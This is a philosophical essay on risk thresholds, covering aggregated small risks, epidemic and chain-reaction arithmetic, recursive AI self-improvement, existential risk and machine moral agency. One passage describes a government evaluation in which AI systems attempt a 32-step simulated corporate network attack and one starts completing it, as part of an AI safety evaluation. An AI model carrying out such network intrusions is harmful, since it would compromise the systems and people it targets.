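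Some scales of danger implicitly combine different dimensions. Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) places AI systems on a "spectrum of dangerousness from completely benign to completely evil". But how malicious a system is differs from how much harm it could do. A malicious program with no abilities may be harmless, and Yampolskiy himself writes that even a benign system may present a significant risk because of its superior intelligence.

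### Why small risks can't all be ignored

People faced with a long list of dangers often dismiss the small ones. Ebert and colleagues call one version of this *checklist reasoning*. For example, a man worries about being late for a meeting. A friend tells him that he could be late only if his car broke down or he got stuck in traffic, that the risk of each is low, and that the risk of being late is therefore low.

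If risk is probability, two low risks can combine into one that isn't low. Suppose "low" means below 1/4. The chance of rolling a 5 with a fair die is 1/6, and so is the chance of rolling a 6, so both risks are low. But the chance of rolling one or the other is 1/3, which is above the threshold.

With only two small risks, the mistake may not matter much. With many, it does. Suppose a person faces 10,000 independent hazards this year, each with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing her. The chance that at least one of them would do so is:

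1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%

The same problem affects *de minimis* risk management, in which regulators rank the things that could go wrong, ignore those whose risk is below a chosen level and analyse the rest. According to Ebert and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration may have been the first to use this method explicitly, in the 1960s, and it is still common in health and environmental regulation. If the level were 1 in 100,000, regulators would ignore all 10,000 hazards, although their combined risk would be nearly 1,000 times that level.

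The result also depends on how people divide up the hazards. A company whose plant has a 1% chance of exploding could list 10,000 separate ways for it to explode, each with a chance of about one in a million, and then dismiss each one as too unlikely to matter.

The 1% figure assumes the hazards are independent. If they tend to occur together, the chance that at least one occurs is lower. In the extreme case, one earthquake might set off all 10,000, and the chance of any happening would be only one in a million. But then they would all happen at once, so ignoring them could still be a bad idea.

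Courts reason in a similar way. To convict someone of theft, a jury in many places must find that he took the property, meant to keep it permanently and didn't have the owner's permission. Jurors apply the standard of reasonable doubt to each element separately. If each finding had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

Ebert and colleagues point out that checklist reasoning is valid on the modal and normic accounts of risk. On the modal account, the closest world where a die lands on 5 or 6 is either the closest world where it lands on 5 or the closest where it lands on 6. The combined risk is therefore only as high as the higher of the two individual risks. The same holds for the most normal worlds on the normic account. Ebert and colleagues take this as a reason to consider other notions of risk, though they are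 open to the idea that the practices themselves need reform.

Reform seems the better response, at least for physical dangers. The bomb that explodes if six particular lottery numbers come up has a 1 in 14 million chance of exploding. If a city contained 10,000 of these bombs, each with a different set of numbers, the chance of an explosion would be about 1 in 1,400. The modal and normic accounts imply that the risk would be the same with 10,000 bombs as with one, which seems implausible.

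Regulators could apply the de minimis level to the total risk instead of to each hazard. They would then have to decide which risks to include. The risks from one factory might be a sensible group, but the risks from everything a person does in a lifetime would exceed any level low enough to ignore. Regulators also can't study every possible accident, but they can leave some out more safely if they keep a running total of what they have omitted.

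### Three kinds of threshold

A de minimis level is a line that people choose, but not every line on a scale of danger is like that. Imagine a river rising beside a town, one centimetre at a time. The depth of the water is continuous, but it could still have three kinds of threshold:

- A *causal threshold* is a level past which a small increase changes how the world behaves. The top of the flood wall is one. Below it, another centimetre makes almost no difference to the town, but above it, water pours into the streets.
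- A *value threshold* is a level past which people hold a loss to be worse in kind, and not only in amount. If the water were deep enough, it would kill everyone in the town, and some people would say that the end of a whole community is worse in a way that counting deaths doesn't capture.
- A *set threshold* is a line that somebody draws. The council might paint a red mark on a post and order people to leave when the water reaches it.

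These thresholds can be at different depths. The council would be wise to paint its mark well below the top of the wall so that people have time to get out. The thresholds also call for different kinds of argument. Engineers can measure the wall, but they can't determine by measurement whether losing the whole town is worse in kind than losing most of it. The council can move its mark whenever it likes, for good or bad reasons.

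There could therefore be a causal threshold even though the water rises smoothly, and the river needn't behave differently at the red mark just because the council chose an exact depth for it.

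## Does danger become different in kind past some level?

The top of a flood wall is a visible causal threshold, but for many dangers the threshold is a number people can only estimate. Epidemics are a good example because the arithmetic is simple.

### When one case leads to another

Epidemiologists write R for the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Suppose a traveller brings a virus into a city where R is 0.9. On average she infects 0.9 people, they infect 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 people between them, and so on. The expected number of cases is:

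1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

At R = 0.9 this comes to 10 cases, including the traveller, and then the outbreak dies out.

If R is above 1, each round of infections tends to be bigger than the last, and a large outbreak shrinks only when too few people are left to infect. In a population where everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else, the share z who catch the virus in a large outbreak solves z = 1 − e^(−Rz). At R = 1.5, z is about 58%.

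| R | Cases in a town of 100,000 | Cases in a city of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.1 | About 18,000 | About 1.8 million |
| 1.5 | About 58,000 | About 5.8 million |

A virus is only slightly more contagious when each infected person infects 1.1 others on average than when each infects 0.9. But below 1 the number of cases hardly depends on the size of the population, while above 1 it grows in proportion to the population. It seems fair to call that a difference in kind.

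The change is less abrupt than it looks in the table, though. At R = 1.01, a large outbreak would infect only about 2% of the population. An outbreak can also die out by chance if the first few people infected don't infect anyone else. In a simple model where the number of people each case infects varies only by chance, about 42% of introductions die out at R = 1.5.

Health officials also rarely know R exactly. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, so there is a 50% chance that it is above 1. If they close some crowded venues and lower the whole range by 0.1, the chance falls to 25%. The threshold is still sharp, but the danger, as far as anyone can judge it, falls gradually as the range moves down.

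### Chain reactions

A nuclear chain reaction follows the same arithmetic. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Engineers write k for the average number of further splits each split causes. Every chain dies out if k is below 1, and the reaction grows if k is above 1.

A nuclear chain reaction holds steady when each fission causes, on average, exactly one more. A power reactor runs at this threshold for most of its working life, so reaching a causal threshold isn't always a disaster.

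This is safe because some neutrons are delayed. In a common type of reactor, most neutrons cause the next split within roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. If they all did, a reactor at k = 1.001 would go through 10,000 rounds in a second, and its power would multiply by 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000. But a small share of the neutrons, less than 1%, come out seconds or even a minute later. As long as the reaction depends on those neutrons to keep going, it grows slowly enough for operators to adjust it. If k rises far enough for the reaction to grow without the late neutrons, nobody can react in time. This second threshold, which engineers call *prompt criticality*, is much more dangerous to cross than the first.

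### Is there a safe dose of radiation?

It can be hard to tell whether a causal threshold exists. Radiation sickness clearly has one, since a small dose doesn't cause even a mild case, but cancer caused by radiation may not. Most regulators use the *linear no-threshold model*, under which any dose raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. But some scientists think cells completely repair the damage from low doses, so doses below some level do no harm.

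A commonly used figure is a 5% extra risk of fatal cancer per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. Suppose a million people each receive a thousandth of a sievert. The linear model predicts:

0.05 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 50 extra deaths

If there is a safe threshold above that dose, there will be none.

Counting the deaths wouldn't settle the matter. If a fifth of people die of cancer anyway, about 200,000 of the million will, and chance alone could easily move that figure by several hundred. Failing to detect harm at very low doses is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Researchers have to extrapolate from higher doses and from what they know about damaged cells, and they disagree about how. The linear model is probably the more cautious choice for setting limits, but a regulator who chooses it under uncertainty hasn't shown that there is no threshold.

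### Steady improvement that looks like a jump

Some apparent thresholds come from the way people measure success. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and one mistake ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). At 99% per step, the figure is about 60%. An observer who counted only finished tasks would see almost none for a long time and then a rapid rise, even though accuracy at each step improved steadily.

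The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI systems on a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. If all the steps were equally hard, independent and impossible to retry, the results would look like this:

| Reliability per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

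The institute's 2026 results fit this pattern loosely, because the real steps vary in difficulty and a system can try again after a mistake. Successive systems got further through the attack on average, and then one began to complete it in some of its attempts. The ability would have seemed sudden to anyone who had counted only complete attacks, but people who had counted steps could have anticipated it.

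A jump in danger can be real even when the underlying ability improves smoothly. An intruder who gets halfway into a network may do little damage, while one who gets all the way in can take it over.

### Could AI research sustain itself?

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. If Good was right, AI research would have a threshold like an epidemic's.

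Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show what is missing from the argument. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one where AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computer chips. Suppose researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms, so that training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing. This may help them find further improvements, but the easy ones are gone. There are three possibilities:

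- If they now find improvements less than twice as fast, the percentage growth rate falls and progress fizzles out.
- If they find them exactly twice as fast, the growth rate stays the same.
- If they find them more than twice as fast, the growth rate rises, and progress accelerates.

In fields from farming to semiconductors, improvements have become harder to find, and people have kept progress going by adding more and more researchers. AI has an extra feedback loop, because better algorithms produce better AI systems, which can help find the next algorithms. But even with a machine doing all the research, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the machine's ability to find them.

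To see where the threshold might be, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities together. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second, x, is how much research effort rises when AI systems improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. The third is how many points better algorithms add, about 6.5 for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. Progress accelerates by itself if:

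1 × x × 6.5 > 1, or x > 0.15

So each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Engineers at Anthropic had reported that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). This is below the 15% threshold even if the engineers' estimate is right, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high. They also think the true figure has been rising.

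The result of this calculation depends heavily on one poorly measured number, the returns to research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from three areas of AI research that range from 1.2 to 1.9. This looks like the same quantity that Cunningham and colleagues set at 1. If so, using 1.2 lowers the threshold from 15% a point to about 13%. Using 1.9 lowers it to about 8%, which would mean that AI research had already crossed it.

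Chan and colleagues think AI research hasn't reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. The group includes staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who used to sound more doubtful. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, quote him speculating in 2015 about a "wall-of-complexity" that limits every kind of intelligence.

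Chan and colleagues estimate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI systems took over all the research, the returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 afterward, and nothing else slowed it down. But many things could. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on expensive computers, and the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion if those experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest models. Training a large model can also take three months or more, no matter how skilled its designers are.

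Cunningham and colleagues describe how such limits could turn an explosion into a short "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 hours of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process instantaneous, training would still use 50 hours, so it could never become more than twice as efficient. They also think AI might speed up only the research whose results are easy to check, and leave much of the economy unchanged.

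*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) takes the comparison with epidemics literally and defines a reproduction number for AI research. The number is the boost that a small improvement in AI could give to later research, multiplied by the share of that boost that gets through testing and into the next system, and divided by how much harder the improvement makes further progress. If the boost is 10%, 60% of it gets through, and progress becomes 5% harder, the reproduction number is 0.10 × 0.60 / 0.05 = 1.2. This is above 1, so the gains grow from one generation of systems to the next.

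On this model, no particular level of intelligence triggers the change. A company with a lot of money and chips could make very fast progress while still below the threshold, or it could pass the threshold without anyone noticing, because the acceleration starts slowly. As in a nuclear reactor, a delay limits the pace. However fast the research goes, the time it takes to build a new system limits how fast gains can multiply. The number can also drop below 1 again when the remaining problems get too hard.

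Burtsev also shows that a whole industry can be above the threshold even when every company in it is below. Suppose there are two companies, and each gain at either one leads to 0.7 of a similar gain there and 0.4 at the other. Neither company could keep the process going alone, but each gain leads to 1.1 gains across the two. Similarly, neighbouring towns can keep an epidemic going by reinfecting each other.

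The newest evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff, including the lead author, worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper. METR's team spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the company's test scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

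METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains part of the reasoning. More computing power didn't cause the speed-up. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but none of them explains why it has lasted.

These figures warrant caution. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Many of the tests have clear right answers, unlike most real work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to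 the public.

Even if the figures are right, they don't show that AI research has passed the threshold, because tools that doubled the speed of research once and gave no further speedup would have produced the same figures so far. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds, which is the point in dispute.

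The productivity reports are more suggestive. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a doubling would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration if the new model scored less than five points higher on the index. But the polls were informal, and a person who writes code 12 times faster doesn't do 12 times as much research if she still has to wait for experiments.

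Results from OpenAI suggest that people are still a bottleneck. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026), the company's AI agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, though researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. On their own, the agents did 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the work of writing code to run finished models. The researchers in charge of the main training stage for GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas. Some said they had developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with the AI.

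Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveys the published research and finds that AI systems can improve how they improve themselves in limited settings, but no study has yet established reliable acceleration. It seems right to conclude that no one has yet shown that AI research has reached the threshold either. It may be close, and a few companies hold most of the data that could show how close.

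### Are some losses worse in kind?

The thresholds discussed so far are causal. The most famous example of a value threshold comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expects most people to say that the greater difference is between peace and the first war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

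Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He argues that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. In a world of 8 billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more, so Parfit would clearly be wrong if only those deaths mattered. His reason is that the survivors of the first war could rebuild and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so the second war would also prevent nearly all of human history.

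But this doesn't yet make extinction worse *in kind*. If extinction is worse because it prevents trillions of future lives, it is worse in amount, and this won't persuade anyone who doubts that people who never exist can lose anything. Someone who believes in a value threshold has to claim that extinction destroys something whose loss no number of ordinary deaths could equal. One candidate is the point of projects that earlier generations began and expected others to continue. A war with survivors could interrupt those projects but not end them.

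Nick Bostrom's definition of *existential risk* includes more than extinction. As Vold and Harris explain, he classifies risks by scope (how many people they affect) and severity (how badly). An existential risk is at the extreme on both, affecting all or almost all future generations and causing either death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. A pandemic that killed many people in one generation would be a *global catastrophic risk* instead. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

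On these definitions, the threshold depends on whether the loss is permanent, not on how many people die. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people, while Parfit's first war might not, since the survivors could recover. Whether the loss from a war is permanent depends on a causal threshold, because there is presumably some number of survivors below which humanity can't recover.

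### Where would the break come?

A standard objection to sharp breaks in value uses a *spectrum* of cases. Suppose someone thinks that one person's permanent paralysis is worse than any number of bruises. We can list injuries between the two, each only slightly less bad than the one before, such as losing a leg, losing a foot, breaking an ankle and spraining it. If a large enough number of each injury outweighs the one before it, then some enormous number of bruises outweighs the paralysis. To reject that conclusion, one must hold that some injury on the list is worse than any number of the next, which is hard to believe when the next is only slightly less bad.

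Some philosophers reply that the break is real but vague, so no particular step is the wrong one. Larry Temkin questions whether "worse than" always carries over from one step to the next. Others accept that enough bruises would be worse than one paralysis.

The objection is weaker against a threshold at extinction, because there is a large difference between some people surviving and none. Suppose humanity needs at least 5,000 survivors to recover. Then a drop from 5,000 survivors to 4,999 would end humanity's chance of recovery as well as one person's life. A threshold that has a cause like this isn't an arbitrary point in a smooth series of values.

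Nobody knows what the minimum is. It might be 500 or 50,000, so each further death would raise the chance of extinction only a little. Not knowing has the same effect for the health officials who don't know R. Even if extinction is far worse than any other loss, the *danger* of extinction can still rise gradually.

### Losses nobody recovers from

Another argument for treating some dangers differently starts from ruin, a loss that ends the game. If humanity has a 1% chance of ruin each year, its chance of lasting a century is:

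0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or about 37%

Its chance of lasting 500 years is less than 1%. A yearly risk that sounds small can therefore be intolerable if people keep taking it.

A series of bets can also have a high average payoff and still be likely to end in ruin. Imagine a gambler who bets everything he has once a year, with a 99% chance of doubling his money and a 1% chance of losing it all. On average, each bet nearly doubles his wealth, so someone who cares only about expected wealth will always bet again. But after a century he has a 63% chance of being broke. An insurance company can accept a small chance of a loss on any one policy because income from its other policies makes up for it, but that income can't make up for a loss that destroys the company.

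The argument depends on the annual risk staying constant. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by 2% of its value each year, to 0.98% in the second year, humanity has about a 61% chance of lasting forever. The 1% figure is also only an illustration. Ord's own estimate is a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century, or a little under 0.2% a year if spread evenly.

The rule also can't be to avoid every possibility of ruin. Death is ruin for the person who dies, yet people accept some risk of it when they drive to work. The argument supports reducing recurring risks and being suspicious of averages, but it doesn't show that any chance of ruin outweighs everything else.

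If extinction is bad enough, though, ordinary expected-value calculations lead to nearly the same conclusion. Suppose a charity can either save 1,000 people for certain or reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. If there would otherwise be 10,000 trillion future people, the second option saves 10,000 lives in expectation, ten times as many as the first. By the same reasoning, almost any project would beat saving the 1,000 if someone could describe how it might prevent extinction. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. It would be worse if extinction were infinitely bad, because any chance of preventing it, however small, would then outweigh saving the 1,000.

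One way out is to ignore probabilities below some level, but this is the de minimis rule again, and it fails for the same reason when many tiny risks add up. Another is to cap how much value a future can have, but then whether another billion people live or die hardly matters once a future is near the cap. A less drastic reply is that nobody can tell a one in a trillion reduction in risk from one in a thousand trillion, or from a slight increase. If so, such estimates shouldn't decide anything. This handles the made-up stories fairly well, and it doesn't affect risks that seem to be near 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, where the expected value of acting doesn't depend on tiny probabilities.

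Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are similarly suspicious of most published numbers about existential risk from AI. *AI going rogue?* reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers and finds many bold claims with little support, including growth models and calculations of "catastrophic tipping points". They think that putting a probability on such an event makes a guess look precise. They also complain that almost none of the papers discuss what AI depends on, such as chips, data centres and money. The philosopher David Thorstad is an exception. He argues that research gets harder over time, that hardware improvements are slowing and that physical limits will eventually stop growth from accelerating.

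The criticism of the older papers seems fair. But Bareis and colleagues ran their search in September 2024 and left out work that wasn't peer-reviewed, so their review doesn't cover the evidence from 2026, which is better in one respect. Cunningham and colleagues build shortages of chips, data and money into their model, and they mention that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also turn the tipping point into a condition that people could check. Checking it would require knowing, among other things, what share of their research budgets AI companies spend on running AI systems to do research, and no company has published that figure.

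## Can being dangerous enough make something a moral agent?

An epidemic becomes far more dangerous once each case causes more than one other on average, but nobody thinks the virus starts doing wrong at that point. The question is harder for things that learn and make choices, such as animals, companies and AI systems. When a machine plans and carries out an attack, describing it only as a hazard, like bad weather, seems to leave something out.

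The best case for calling such things moral agents comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, who want to do ethics without first settling what has a mind. Their argument has roughly three steps:

1. An *agent* is anything that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, when someone describes it at a suitable level of detail.
2. An action counts morally if it can cause moral good or evil.
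3. An agent that can perform such actions is a moral agent.

Danger is relevant at the second step, because being able to cause evil is enough to pass it. But a slightly dangerous agent passes it as easily as a very dangerous one, and so would an agent that could only do good. So even this argument doesn't give an amount of danger at which something becomes a moral agent.

### What counts as an agent?

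The three conditions are weaker than they sound. A thing is *interactive* if it and its surroundings can act on each other, *autonomous* if it can change its own state without an outside prompt, and *adaptable* if experience can change the rules it follows.

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, give some examples. A stone meets none of the conditions, and a pendulum meets only the second. A program that screens job applications may meet all three, and since its decisions can help or harm people, it would be a moral agent.

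Whether something meets the conditions also depends on which of its features the observer considers. Floridi and Sanders call this set of features a *level of abstraction*. Floridi's later chapter, *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, explains this with Menace, a machine made of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it might face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. Its operator chooses a move by drawing a bead at random from the matching box. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move Menace made, so it is less likely to make those moves again. After a draw or a win, the operator adds beads.

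- Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and choose moves, but can't see it learn. At this level it isn't adaptable.
- Someone who watches a whole tournament sees it improve, so it is adaptable and therefore an agent.
- Someone who knows what is in the boxes sees a fixed rule for adding and removing beads. What looked like a change in the rules is only a change in the number of beads, so Menace is no longer an agent.

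Floridi thinks the tournament view fits most modern software, because users can't see the code. He says this doesn't make agency a matter of opinion, since people can compare levels and judge which one suits their purpose.

Still, Menace doesn't change when somebody opens a box. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* replies to Floridi and Sanders from the designer's point of view. If a program is controlled by a table of instructions that it can't modify, the designer can see that it differs from a human being even if the user can't. The paper concludes that such a program isn't a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. *Levels of abstraction and morality* also criticises their theory, which holds that moral agents are essentially systems viewed through a particular level of abstraction. The designer's objection seems right, at least when people are deciding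 whom to blame, because a company shouldn't be able to turn its product into a moral agent by keeping the code secret.

### What the "morality threshold" measures

Floridi and Sanders describe morality as a "threshold", meaning a limit on what an agent does that separates good agents from bad ones. It is not a level of danger past which a thing becomes a moral agent, though the word could suggest that.

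To apply it, people choose something to measure and a maximum acceptable value, the *tolerance*. Suppose the owner of an email filter will tolerate up to 1% of messages going to the wrong folder. The filter is a moral agent whether it misfiles 12 messages out of 2,000 (0.6%), which makes it morally good, or 30 (1.5%), which makes it morally bad.

This is a set threshold, and it doesn't measure danger. Suppose the filter has a hidden fault that would make it delete every message on 29 February, but the owner happens to replace the filter in January. The filter never exceeded the limit, so it was a good agent by this test, although it was dangerous all along.

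### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi accepts the objection that nobody can sensibly blame an email filter, but distinguishes accountability from responsibility. An agent is *accountable* for any good or evil it is the source of. It is *responsible* only if it also had the mental states that make praise or blame appropriate, such as knowing what it was doing.

In Floridi's terms, a search-and-rescue dog that saves someone's life is accountable for a good deed, even though the search is only a game to the dog. Oedipus, who in the Greek myth killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, was accountable for both acts in this sense but not responsible for them.

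Floridi suggests that people could censure an accountable machine by modifying, isolating or deleting it. He doesn't think this would punish the machine, just as building higher banks doesn't punish a river that floods.

The comparison with a river is awkward for Floridi. A river can be the source of a disaster, and engineers can modify it, but nobody calls it accountable. He can reply that a river doesn't learn, but it isn't obvious why learning should matter morally if having a mind doesn't. A better reply is that people can set standards of conduct for an agent, while a code of conduct for a river would be absurd. Floridi goes through 16 ethical guidelines in the 1992 code of the ACM, a professional body for computing, and thinks all but one make sense for software. But people can also set a standard for how many bolts a machine drops, and meeting that standard is little evidence that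 the machine is moral.

### Five dangerous things

Floridi and Sanders never claim that danger is enough without agency. Some familiar dangers show what happens if we drop their other conditions.

An earthquake can kill more people than any murderer. Floridi notes that a man described only by his effects on his surroundings looks no different from an earthquake, and concludes that such a description leaves out too much. An earthquake lacks adaptability because it doesn't learn from experience. A stronger earthquake doesn't learn either, so being more dangerous doesn't bring it any closer to being an agent.

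*A virus* is a harder case. A single virus particle does nothing until it meets a cell, so it isn't autonomous in any interesting sense. But over several years, a lineage of flu viruses infects people, mutates without prompting and evolves to evade their immunity. At that level it arguably meets all three conditions, and it certainly does harm. Floridi and Sanders could say that evolution isn't learning, because the old viruses die and new ones replace them. But companies also change by replacing their staff, and Floridi counts organisations as agents. If the flu is a moral agent, the term is too broad to be much use.

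The danger from a virus can still make *people* responsible. Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, start from the traditional distinction between natural evil, such as floods and disease, and moral evil, such as war and torture. They point out that natural evil becomes moral evil as people gain the power to prevent it. If anyone died of smallpox now, it would be somebody's fault, although the virus is no more a moral agent than it was in the Middle Ages. They also mention healthy people who carry a disease without knowing it. Such a person is a moral agent and may be very dangerous, but she spreads the disease as a natural cause, like contaminated water.

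A tiger responds to its surroundings, acts without prompting and learns. Floridi and Sanders accept that animals can be moral agents, so the tiger probably qualifies. A lamb also learns, and it can do a little harm by knocking over a child. The tiger is far more dangerous, but it meets their conditions for moral agency no better than the lamb does.

A toddler with a loaded gun is perhaps the clearest test, because we can remove the danger without changing the child. She could kill someone with the gun, but could do little harm once an adult takes it away. For Floridi and Sanders, she is a moral agent with or without the gun. Under stricter theories, she is not a moral agent in either case because she doesn't understand that killing is wrong, though the adult who left the gun within reach already was one. No plausible theory implies that picking up the gun made her a moral agent.

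A corporation responds to customers and rivals, makes decisions through its own procedures and changes its strategy after failures. A chemical company is more dangerous than a bookshop because it could poison a town, but both can break promises, and a court can hold both to their contracts. They count as moral agents because they have procedures for making and revising decisions, and perhaps also because the people who carry out those procedures understand reasons.

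Danger might still be evidence of moral agency in some cases. A fraudster is dangerous partly because he knows what people believe and what would hurt them, and the same knowledge helps a decent person see why fraud is wrong. If an AI system became dangerous by getting much better at understanding people, it might also have gained some of what a moral agent needs. But the evidence would come from its abilities, since a mutation could make a virus just as dangerous without giving it any understanding.

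### Does a moral agent need a mind?

Himma's *Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency* presents a stricter view, which most people probably hold without thinking about it. On this view, a moral agent must be able to choose freely and to know right from wrong. Someone whom an attacker has drugged into an uncontrollable rage doesn't meet the first condition.

To meet the second condition, a moral agent must have concepts such as "wrong", grasp basic principles, notice which facts make a principle relevant and apply it correctly to clear cases. The toddler can't see, for example, that pointing a loaded gun at someone's head and pulling the trigger falls under the rule against harming people.

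Himma thinks both conditions presuppose consciousness. In his view, praise and censure make sense only for a being that can feel something like pride or shame, so it would be irrational to censure an unconscious computer, however sophisticated.

Chatbots can now state a moral principle, pick out the relevant facts and apply the principle to a new case, though people dispute whether they understand any of it. If they do, then on Himma's account only a lack of free choice or consciousness would exclude them from moral agency. Nobody has a reliable test for either, so the account may be correct about what a moral agent is but hard to apply to the cases people most want to decide.

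Johnson, in *Computer systems*, agrees that computers aren't moral agents. She thinks their behaviour meets four of the five traditional conditions for moral agency, but they fail a key one because they have no mental states. Even if we could describe them as having mental states, they would lack *intendings to act*, which she thinks come from an agent's freedom.

But Johnson treats computers differently from rocks or rivers. She calls computers "moral entities" because, unlike natural objects, they have a kind of intentionality, meaning that they are directed at something. This is a sensible way to separate a landslide from a badly designed set of brakes. Neither has a mind, but people designed the brakes to do a job, so we can criticise the design and the people who chose it. Brey (2014) similarly proposes calling the parts of a network that have moral implications "moral factors". An artefact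 can then matter morally without being a moral agent.

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also side with the traditional account, after comparing it with Floridi's. They distinguish behaviour, which we can explain by its causes, from action, which we can also explain by the agent's reasons, as when a man drinks a glass of milk because he believes it will quench his thirst. A hiring program can treat applicants unfairly without having any idea of justice. They argue that Floridi extends moral agency to more things only by removing much of its moral content, and that a machine can play a moral role without being a moral agent.

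Floridi could answer that this assumes morality requires a mind, which he denies. But the flu and the lamb suggest that Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri have a point about the content. Neither side thinks a mindless machine deserves blame. They mostly disagree about whether being the source of good or evil is enough for something to be called a "moral agent".

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, keeps the human model of a moral agent but thinks we should judge by appearances whether something fits it. We can't look inside other people's minds, so in ordinary life, and even in court, we hold them responsible based on how they appear to us. If a robot appeared to choose freely and understand morality, we would be justified in giving it *virtual* responsibility and, at most, virtual blame. A speed bump changes how people drive, but it doesn't appear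 to be an agent.

In 2009, Coeckelbergh thought no robot came close to this standard. He thought that until one did, people should blame robots' users and designers for bad outcomes, unless those users and designers could show they weren't responsible.

One problem with judging by appearance is that designers control it. A harmless companion robot that apologises in a trembling voice might seem more responsible than a plain grey box that could black out a city. A company could also make its product seem remorseful and hope that customers blame it instead of the company. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has warned that treating machines as agents could shift blame away from the people who make them. Coeckelbergh says that some judgements based on appearance are better than others, but he gives up the usual way of explaining why it would be a mistake to be fooled by a convincing fake.

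### Who answers for the risks a machine takes?

If the machine can't be held responsible for the harm it does, it may seem that nobody can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports Andreas Matthias' argument that a "responsibility gap" is growing as computers become more complex and people have less direct control over them.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, suggests seeing such a machine as a *moral proxy*, which makes decisions on behalf of human beings, though it is often unclear which ones. A self-driving car might act for its owner, whom Thoma calls a low-level agent, or for a high-level agent, such as its manufacturer or a regulator, who can control what many cars do at once.

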